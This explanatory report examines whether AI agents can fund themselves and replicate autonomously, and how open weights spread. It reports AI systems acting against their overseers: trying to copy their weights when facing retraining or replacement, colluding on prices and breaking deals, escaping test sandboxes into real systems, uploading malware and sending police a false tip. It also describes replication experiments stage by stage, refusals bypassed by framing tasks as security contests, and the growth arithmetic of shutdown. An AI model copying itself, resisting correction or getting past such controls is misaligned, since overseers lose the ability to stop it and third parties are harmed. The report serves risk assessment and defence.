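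A similar agent at a newspaper's offices did worse. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In a later project, an agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales but lost money on one publicity event, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence. The sales figure doesn't subtract Mona's expenses, so it isn't profit.

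Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and handling refunds. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported a top average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, apparently in a version where three models ran competing machines. That is about $31 a day, less than the $48 a day it costs to run the imaginary agent. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the standard test.

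Model fees could greatly change these results. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, each run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, and the agent's instructions put the price at $100 per million. A year's output would therefore cost $6,000 to $10,000. The best balance in that summary, from an earlier set of models, is $7,204. If the benchmark deducts the fees from the balance, the agent has already paid them, but if it does not, they would consume most or all of the money. Cheaper models would reduce the fees without reducing earnings if they ran the business equally well.

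Online work avoids the need to move goods. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which is about $29 a day, or roughly 10 cents a post. That daily income would cover MiniMax's claimed running cost of $24 a day but not the $48 in the example. The result is self-reported and covers only one week, so it is weak evidence of a steady income.

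The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as animation and game development. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5 per cent of projects. Models have improved a lot since then, so the current rate is probably much higher. An agent with a 2.5 per cent success rate would fail 39 out of 40 clients and soon run out of them, even if its few successes paid for all its computing. If each project pays $200, for example, the agent earns an average of $5 per attempt and makes a profit if an attempt costs less than that.

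Qu and colleagues conclude from this index and a similar test that agents can already cover their operating costs on a range of tasks. They acknowledge that benchmarks differ greatly from real markets, because most benchmarks give an agent one isolated task at a time. A self-funding agent would also have to find customers, collect payment and look for new work when demand changed.

### Six agents that had to earn their keep

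The most direct test of these abilities is the experiment in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers released six agents onto the real internet for about twelve weeks and told none of them how to make a living. The agents ran on the OpenClaw program and used several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Some of the same researchers had already built a program described in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), which they ran in 2022 on an Ethereum test network, where the money has no real value.

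The researchers gave the agents a starting balance of $600 and deducted the cost of every model call from it. The money ran out before any agent earned enough to keep running. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, on day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and put on sale. This was the first income any of them had earned outside a task set by the researchers. By then, the allowance alone had come to more than $500.

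If every new copy cost $15 a day to run and took 85 days to make its first sale, it would spend $1,275 before earning anything. With the $12 daily surplus from the earlier example, the population would then grow by less than 1 per cent a day, even if nobody shut down any copies.

The agents wrote essays, built websites and composed more than a thousand pieces of music, but almost nobody paid for their work. Masumori and colleagues found that models were competent at solving problems set by others but much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. They also attribute the low earnings to the outside world, which gives agents almost no way to make money. The experiment had only six agents, and the researchers kept changing the system while it ran. More recent models might do better, and so might an agent whose owner had set it up for one profitable trade.

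The researchers also provided help that the $15 allowance doesn't include. They created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added features the agents asked for. They had rewritten OpenClaw's default instructions, which had told agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. An agent in a commercial setting might need less help, but somebody would have to pay for any help it did need.

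### Identity checks and how owners get past them

Many services are designed for human customers. OpenLife's agents encountered phone verification and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. Spore.fun's agents depended on X, which requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. Banks and freelance platforms check identities partly to prevent fraud, so an agent with no legal identity has trouble opening an account even if its work is honest.

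The simplest lawful solution is for the owner to open the accounts and let the agent use them where the service's rules allow it. The owner can then sign contracts, receive payments and pay any tax. The owner can also stop the agent by closing the accounts. The law generally holds developers and operators responsible for what their software does. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

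Other routes depend less on the owner. Some services sell model access or servers for cryptocurrency, and a website called RentaHuman lets agents hire people for physical tasks. Qu and colleagues note that a blockchain's own rules do not let anyone disable a crypto wallet. But most x402 payments use the stablecoin USDC, and its issuer, Circle, can freeze the tokens in a wallet. Facilitators are another possible point of control. Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator handled 63.5 per cent of the x402 payments on Base. However, an agent it refused might switch to another. Laws requiring cloud companies to identify their customers could restrict these routes further.

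Qu and colleagues also discuss giving agents a limited legal identity, somewhat like a company's. An agent could then carry insurance, and a court could fine it or seize its funds. Qu and colleagues would keep developers liable too, since owners might otherwise use the agent to escape responsibility. Legal identity would make it easier for agents to do business, but it would also give governments a new way to stop them.

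### Competition between agents

An agent that finds a profitable line of work will attract competitors, including its own copies. Revenue per agent then falls unless demand grows as fast as the number of agents. In the hypothetical population with 5 per cent daily shutdowns, growth stops when daily revenue per agent falls from $60 to $55.50, because the remaining $7.50 surplus pays only for replacing the copies that are shut down. If customers spent a total of $55,500 a day on that kind of work, the market could support 1,000 agents.

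Agents could try to keep prices up by agreeing not to undercut one another. In the vending competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals but soon sold below it, Vending Times reports. Human competitors would also use AI to cut costs and, unlike the agents, would have no trouble opening a bank account.

Price competition puts agents at a disadvantage if they spend money on things that don't bring in customers. Suppose one version of the imaginary agent spends an extra $6 a day checking that its work is safe and honest. When revenue is $60, its growth before shutdowns falls to 4 per cent a day. If hosts shut down 5 per cent of all agents each day, however they behave, the careful version shrinks by 1 per cent a day while the careless one grows by 3 per cent. But if good behaviour reduces the careful version's shutdown rate to 1 per cent, the two grow equally fast. Hosts could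 therefore still influence which traits spread among self-supporting agents, as long as they could tell the careful agents from the careless ones.

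## Can an AI system copy itself without permission?

Autonomous replication means that a system obtains compute and starts working copies of itself without human help during the process. A self-funding agent still has to find companies that will sell it compute, but a system that broke into other people's machines, or obtained them by fraud, would not need even that much consent. The second step of the objection from human control, that people grant the resources, would be false for any system that could reliably replicate autonomously.

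Researchers have been testing language models for this ability for several years. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues examined whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that the consequences of self-replication could range from a nuisance, such as a malicious spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and may be especially hard to reverse.

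### The four stages of replication

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, divide autonomous replication into four stages:

1. Obtaining resources: the system gets hold of machines, or of money to rent them.
2. Obtaining weights: it copies the model's weights from wherever their owner keeps them.
3. Starting a copy: it installs the weights and supporting software on a new machine and gets the copy to respond.
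4. Persisting: the copy keeps running for a long time, despite faults, unpaid bills and people who want to remove it.

A system has to get through all four stages, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. A system that succeeded at each stage 80 per cent of the time would complete all four in only 41 per cent of attempts. Most experiments cover only some of the stages. Researchers often give the model a machine or the weights, and they usually tell it to replicate, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the model had to do for itself.

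### Copying without a break-in

The earliest results were for the third stage. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University gave two open models access to a computer's command line and told them to replicate themselves. According to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, each model had to work out which files it consisted of, copy them and start a second instance on the same computer or a connected one. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 90 per cent. The models overcame many obstacles on their own, but one shut itself down by restarting the computer to try to fix a fault.

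Forte's *Tehisintellekt suudab nüüd ennast kloonida. Eksperdid on mures* reports that these percentages come from ten trials per model. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 76 per cent for Llama and from 60 to 98 per cent for Qwen. In March 2025 the Fudan team reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could copy themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of those systems, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

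Critics objected that the Fudan studies had skipped the hard stages. The models already had access to the machines and the weights, and nobody tried to remove the copies. Installing a model is also routine work that a technician can automate with a short script. The experiments did show that a system can start a copy of itself without being at the frontier, so the other three stages are the main obstacles.

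Black and colleagues tested all four, but as separate tasks. They gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups and measured how likely each model was to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five, had better than even odds in 15 of the groups, and in 9 when the tasks were at their hardest. If the attempts are independent, a model can reach even odds on this measure by succeeding in only 6.7 per cent of them.

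The models could rent machines from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that companies run on new customers and setting up copies that kept running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating but that the ability could emerge soon, especially if people helped. Air and colleagues note that AISI's measurements of replication ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

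### Breaking in and copying in one run

In a study published by Palisade Research in May 2026, Air and colleagues had a model break into a machine and copy itself there in a single run. They say they were the first to do this. Each run began with an agent on one machine and a vulnerable website on another. The researchers told the agent to break in and install a complete model, along with the software that turns it into an agent, and then gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

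| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
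| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of its attempts, but it was installing a Qwen model, which the researchers supplied because Claude is a closed model. The new copies inherited Qwen's behaviour and none of Claude's, so Claude did not reproduce in Lewontin's sense. They were also much less able than Claude to make further copies, since the same Qwen model succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own attempts.

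Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, and it is the more worrying case because it needs only one data-centre chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Even with a success rate of 33 per cent, a population could still grow if each copy could keep trying. A copy that made one attempt an hour for a day would produce about eight others, if it found enough targets.

Counting refusals as failures greatly lowers some of these rates. GPT-5.4's drops from 33 to 15 per cent and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19 to 7 per cent. But refusals offer little protection in an open model. Air and colleagues got around many refusals by describing the task as a security contest or a safety test, and anyone who has the weights can remove safety training by fine-tuning.

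The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It set up four machines with different cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, the model copied itself to the second machine, the copy there copied itself to the third, and that copy copied itself to the fourth. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

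One successful chain shows that this is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would happen. If each step succeeded one time in three, three successes in a row would occur about once in 27 tries. In a separate series of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers started each step from a saved copy of an earlier success. The second step produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs. At the third step, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs and produced a working copy in 6.

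Critics pointed out that the targets were deliberately weak, and Air and colleagues acknowledge this. Each website had one flaw that was easy to exploit and none of the defences that a company would normally have. It also stored login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The researchers gave the agent the address of its target, and each target had chips powerful enough to run the model. The experiment therefore did not test whether the agent could find such machines, which Air and colleagues expect to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory because few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips.

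In June 2026, a team led from Toronto described a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that uses a language model to plan its attacks. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, the worm found weaknesses about 80 per cent of the time, exploited them in about 53 per cent of those cases and replicated after 88 per cent of the successful exploits. Multiplied together, these figures give an overall success rate of about 37 per cent. The researchers built the worm to spread and gave it ready-made tools for the copying steps, which partly explain the 88 per cent. They worked in an isolated network and withheld some details of their method to prevent misuse.

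### Anthropic's experiments with television boxes

Few servers have chips that can run a large model, but homes contain an enormous number of cheap, poorly secured devices. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, published experiments on whether a model could run on such devices.

The team bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in all. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4 26B, so the researchers split the model across all 15. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), the model produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, it would take about 43 minutes to write a 1,000-token plan. The experiment showed that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model, but it did not test whether the model could take over the hardware, because the researchers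 had connected the boxes themselves.

A second experiment tested whether small models could set themselves up on unfamiliar machines. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including small computers, Macs and gaming graphics cards. It improved when each generation left notes for the next about what had worked. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives success rates of 45 per cent for the first generation and 61 to 84 per cent for later ones. The notes were passed on like the memory files of a text-defined agent, so a lineage could get better at spreading without any change to its weights.

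The small models could do many of the steps but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a much larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did complete it, spreading to all eight test devices in four of five trials. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), stronger models also succeeded.

The researchers had simplified this test by simulating the devices and leaving them open, so breaking in took almost no skill. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) explains that they left out the break-in because earlier work had shown that small models could manage it. Anthropic called the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

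GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each one instead of copying itself. If someone had switched off that server, the spread would probably have stopped, because no small model in the study could complete the sequence alone. Like Palisade's experiment with Claude, the test measured how well a strong model can install a weaker one.

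Anthropic estimates that small models could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, small models able to carry their own weights would follow soon after. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that within a year AI might take over "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked devices.

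This forecast is ambitious. GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June, has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*. A 30-billion-parameter model, about one twenty-fifth of the size, would have to match its performance in the test within about six and a half months. That is not absurd, since Air and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter model already equalled GPT-5.4 at copying a model onto a weak target. But even if the forecast is correct, it would only mean that a small model could complete the simplified test. Anthropic has not shown a system spreading among real household devices or through commercial data centres.

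Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, suspects a commercial motive, because Anthropic sells closed models and limits on open ones would hurt its rivals. The same article concedes that Anthropic recommends no new rules for AI companies, only defences such as monitoring internet traffic and banning default passwords. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems. People have successfully run botnets of hijacked household devices for years without AI.

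### What the researchers supplied

| Test | Told to replicate? | Obtaining resources | Obtaining weights | Starting a copy | Persisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 and 2025 | Yes | Supplied | Supplied | Real | Not tested |
| Black and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, through separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks |
| Palisade, Qwen models | Yes | Real break-in to a weak target at a known address | Real, but already on the first machine | Real | Not tested |
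| Palisade, Claude and GPT | Yes | Real break-in to a weak target at a known address | Another model's weights, supplied | Real | Not tested |
| Toronto-led worm | Yes, by design | Real attacks in an isolated network | Helper tools supplied | Helper tools supplied | Not measured |
| Anthropic, GLM-5.2 | Yes | Simulated devices, left open | A smaller model's weights, supplied | Done on simulated devices | Not tested |

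No test required an AI system to copy itself to a well-defended target and keep the copy running while somebody tried to remove it. Persistence is the least studied stage, although it matters most for natural selection. A copy that runs for ten minutes in a laboratory leaves no descendants unless it spreads within that time.

The tests also measured ability, not inclination. Air and colleagues cite three studies of what models do without a direct order to copy themselves. In one, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a group of servers. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that their owners planned to replace them. In the third, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model then tried to copy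 its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent for a control.

Researchers had designed all of these situations to provoke the behaviour. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. A system with no inclination to spread could still do so if a criminal or a government told it to, which Air and colleagues consider a threat in its own right. Whoever released the system would have chosen to start it but might not be able to stop it.

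### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI models broke into the systems of real organisations in 2026, but the published accounts do not describe any model copying its own weights or keeping compute for its own use. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test, several of its models had gained access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security tests and found that its models had also reached real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

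Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came closest to spreading something. It wrote malicious software and uploaded it to a public library of programs, and 15 systems belonging to other people downloaded and ran the software before somebody removed it, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). But the software was not a copy of the model and could not have planned a further attack as Mythos 5 could.

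Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how the model gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and changed its settings to make access easier. Such a change could help a system persist. But the model was trying to finish a security exercise, had attempted to quit eight times, and appeared to believe that the machine was part of the exercise.

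Anthropic published another report in October about models that misbehaved on real websites. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) mentions models exploiting server flaws and getting around limits on data access. In one case, a Claude model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. None of the cases Exame describes involves a model copying itself.

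The incidents are still relevant to the first stage because they show that models can gain unauthorised access to real machines. Critics of Palisade's study had reason to doubt this from the study alone, since its targets were weak. The incidents also show that a mistake in setting up a test can give a model an unintended opportunity. After gaining access, a model would still need to move its weights to the new machine and keep a copy running there, and the developers' accounts mention neither step.

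### Why a stolen frontier model is hard to run

Moving the weights is much harder for a frontier model than for a small one. A model must hold all its weights in memory to run at a useful speed. GLM-5.2, with its 744 billion parameters, shows how much more hardware a large model needs:

| | 27 billion parameters | 744 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Size at 4 bits per parameter | 13.5 GB | 372 GB |
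| Data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory | 1 | At least 5 |
| Television boxes with 4 GB of memory | At least 4 | At least 93 |
| Transfer at 1 gigabit per second | Under 2 minutes | About 50 minutes |
| Upload at 10 megabits per second | 3 hours | 3.4 days |

These are minimum figures, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and a television box needs some for its operating system. Anthropic used 15 boxes for a 26-billion-parameter model. The chips running a large model must also exchange data quickly, which they can do inside one server but not across scattered homes. Leading developers do not usually publish the size of their closed models, so GLM-5.2 is only a stand-in for what a thief would have to copy.

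A closed model would first have to get its weights past the developer's security. A transfer of hundreds of gigabytes is easier to notice than one of 13.5 gigabytes, and a developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The obstacle would be smaller for a model that started unauthorised copies on its developer's machines, where the weights and chips are already in place.

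The second stage is unnecessary if the model is open. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though the researchers had not suggested it. Open models are also not far behind closed ones. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable of carrying out cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. Someone who wanted to release a capable replicator would therefore have little reason to steal a frontier model.

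An AI system can also run without weights of its own. TechRadar describes Anthropic's concern about agents that steal people's login details and use them to run on a commercial model. Like the agents defined by text files, such a system would have little to copy, but the company providing the model could block the stolen account.

### How detection and shutdown affect growth

Anthropic warns that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes a warning that people may soon be unable to stop an AI that has escaped their control. But as with self-funding agents, defenders can shrink the population without removing every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the remaining ones can replace them.

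Speed would help a replicator that used powerful servers. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a 2024 industry report that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than a million in 20 hours, though suitable servers would run out long before then. Defenders could look for large file transfers and unusual use of chips, but both are routine at companies that work with AI.

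A replicator on household devices would have far more possible hosts but would spread more slowly. Centrum.cz reports that Anthropic's small model needed 28 to 51 hours to set itself up and a larger one needed 71 to 150. Defenders would have days to react, and a television box that suddenly receives several gigabytes is easier to notice than a busy AI server. TechRadar notes that a replicator could hide better by copying itself more slowly, but that would also slow its growth.

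An older botnet gives some idea of how quickly people can clean up. According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, internet providers cleared 92 per cent of infections by a botnet called Mirai in 14 days by isolating infected networks. If they removed the same fraction each day, that was 16.5 per cent a day. Suppose each copy of a replicator makes one attempt to spread per cycle, and that a share s of attempts succeed. If a share q of copies survives the cycle, the population is multiplied by (1 + s)q. Using Anthropic's set-up times and the success rates from its experiment with notes, the results are:

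| Hours per attempt | Copies that survive the cycle | Multiplier at 45% success | Multiplier at 84% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 81% | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| 51 | 68% | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| 71 | 59% | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 150 | 32% | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The population grows where the multiplier is above 1. At 51 hours per attempt, the population would slowly die out at the first generation's success rate, but would grow by a quarter every two days at the best later rate. At 150 hours, quarantine would shrink the population even if every attempt succeeded. The calculation probably overestimates growth, because it assumes that every copy can find and break into a new device without taking extra time. But it also assumes that providers act as fast against an unfamiliar AI system as they did against Mirai, and that the system does not learn to avoid them.

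Even a large population of this kind would have little computing power. Anthropic based its scenario's size on Kimwolf, a real botnet that infected about two million devices. According to Centrum.cz, the company estimated that a network of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with the combined power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Renting that many chips at $3 an hour each would cost $120 an hour. A criminal with money would do better to rent the chips, although copies in people's homes would not depend on a company that can close a renter's account.

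## Who decides on copies once model weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights agrees to every future copy and cannot withdraw that agreement, so people can download the model without breaking into anything. With a closed model, the developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or replace the model, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights.

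Once model weights are published, each holder decides alone whether to run, alter or republish the model. People still make all these decisions, so the third step of the objection from human control, that people decide which systems reproduce, remains literally true. But nobody can decide for all the copies. If someone found a serious flaw and almost every holder deleted the model, the few who kept it could still run as many copies as they could pay for.

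### How widely have open models spread?

Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. About half of those models have fewer than 200 total downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found a similar concentration among the 3,000 most-downloaded models in July 2026, where the top ten had 24.8 per cent of downloads. The most downloaded model, with 255.4 million downloads, was a small program that turns sentences into numbers for search engines, not a chatbot.

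Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and counted 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, compared with 476 million for Meta's Llama. The share of new derivatives (fine-tuned variants and adapters) based on Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026.

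By August 2026, Hugging Face listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. The same figures imply about 58,000 for Meta. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, but the count depends on the definition. In March, Hugging Face counted about 113,000, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the Qwen name.

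Downloads are a poor measure of running copies. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests that fetch the same model repeatedly. A company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds only one to the total. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi models accounted for the largest shares of open-model text in January 2026, at 31 and 27 per cent.

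Download counts claimed by companies need particular care. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February, a pace that would give about 920 million in six months. Alibaba may have counted more models or more websites than they did.

Individuals now have a good deal of influence over which versions of a model other people run. Hugging Face, citing the study *Economies of Open Intelligence*, reports that models from independent developers rose from 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Many of these developers compress or adapt a company's model and publish the result, so their users may never download the original.

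### The family trees of open models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of how open models change from parent to child. It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and uses developers' records of which model they built theirs from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 children had descendants of their own.

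To measure inheritance, the researchers treated each model's metadata (labels such as its licence, languages and task) as its DNA. They converted the labels into word counts, giving rarer terms more weight, and scored the similarity between models from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). Related models were much more alike than models picked at random.

Siblings, however, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, because each sibling would differ from the parent in its own way. Laufer and colleagues conclude that people tend to change models in similar ways. Part of the resemblance could also arise because many developers use the same tools, which fill in some documentation automatically.

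The study's mutation rate measures how much a child's labels differ from its parent's. If A is the parent's set of labels and B is the child's, the rate is:

m = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For a trait that can have several labels, such as language, the rate is 1 minus the fraction of all the parent's and child's labels that they share. If the parent supports English, French and Chinese and the child supports only English, the rate is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For a trait with a single value, such as the licence, the rate is 1 if the value changed and 0 if it did not.

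| Trait | Usual change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Changed in 15% of 320,065 cases, mostly from commercial or restrictive terms towards looser ones |
| Languages | Fewer languages, with a strong drift towards English |
| Documentation | About half as long, and more often written automatically |
| Task | Changed in 23% of cases, broadly from basic language processing towards generating text and then classification |

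The researchers tested whether these changes had a consistent direction by looking for the ordering of licences that fitted the most changes. The best ordering fitted 84 per cent of them, whereas an ordering would fit only about half if the changes were random.

The drift in licences matters most for human control, because a licence is how a publisher attaches conditions to copies it can no longer recall. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model to include the same terms, and it forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. But when developers changed this licence, they most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rules. The original terms still apply, but people who download the child model may never learn of them. If 15 per cent of licences change in each generation, about 39 per cent of great-grandchildren have at least one licence change in their ancestry.

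### Popularity and selection

These drifts do not show that models with looser licences or shorter documentation leave more descendants. A trait can become more common because parents that have it produce more offspring, which is selection, or because offspring differ from their parents in a consistent direction. The geneticist George Price separated the two effects in an equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

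Here z is the value of a trait, w is a parent's number of offspring and Δz is the average difference between a parent and its offspring. A bar marks an average, and E means the average over all parents. The first term is selection, and the second is change during transmission.

Suppose half of a group of models have loose licences (z = 1) and half have strict ones (z = 0). Each model has ten children, and developers loosen the licences of 30 per cent of the strictly licensed models' children. The share of loose licences rises from 50 to 65 per cent without any selection, because every parent has the same number of children. If instead the loosely licensed models have 15 children each, the strictly licensed ones have five, and nobody changes a licence, the share rises to 75 per cent through selection alone.

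Laufer and colleagues measured how children differ from their parents, which belongs to the second term. They hypothesise that the market and developers' habits push models in these directions. Because they studied labels, not behaviour, their results cannot show whether deceptive or flattering models leave more descendants than honest ones.

Qwen's huge number of derivatives also doesn't show that developers choose models for their behavior. theCUBE Research credits Qwen's range of sizes, which lets developers move from a small model to a large one within the same family. Rai points to Alibaba's distribution through its own cloud service and to a feedback effect in which each new derivative attracts more users. Any of these could make Qwen popular even if its models behaved exactly like their rivals. To test for selection on a trait, researchers could publish variants of one model that differ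 only in that trait, such as how readily they flatter users, and compare how many derivatives developers make from each.

Thousands of developers choose which derivatives to make, but most of them now start from Alibaba's Qwen weights, so Qwen's traits spread widely. A tendency that Alibaba overlooked could reach many lineages at once, unless further training removed it.

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

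In 2026, open models were only months behind closed ones. Publishing them would matter less if they were much weaker. Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May with models that had earlier held the top score on an index combining many benchmarks. On average, the open model was four months behind, slightly more than the three months Epoch found for January 2023 to October 2025.

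The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was clearly better after allowing for statistical uncertainty. If the open model had to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be wider still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

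For cyberattacks, AISI put the gap at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks testing specific skills. On longer simulated attacks, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

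AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure does not prove that the gap has widened again. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

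A closed developer that restricts a dangerous ability may therefore gain less than a year before open models have it too. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, but cautions that it may not hold for the large jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### What hardware does a holder need?

Anyone can download a large open model, but few people can run one at home. The table shows how much memory the weights alone occupy at 4 bits per parameter. The largest entry comes from Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of 15 releases from June and July.

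| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | A consumer graphics card with 8 GB |
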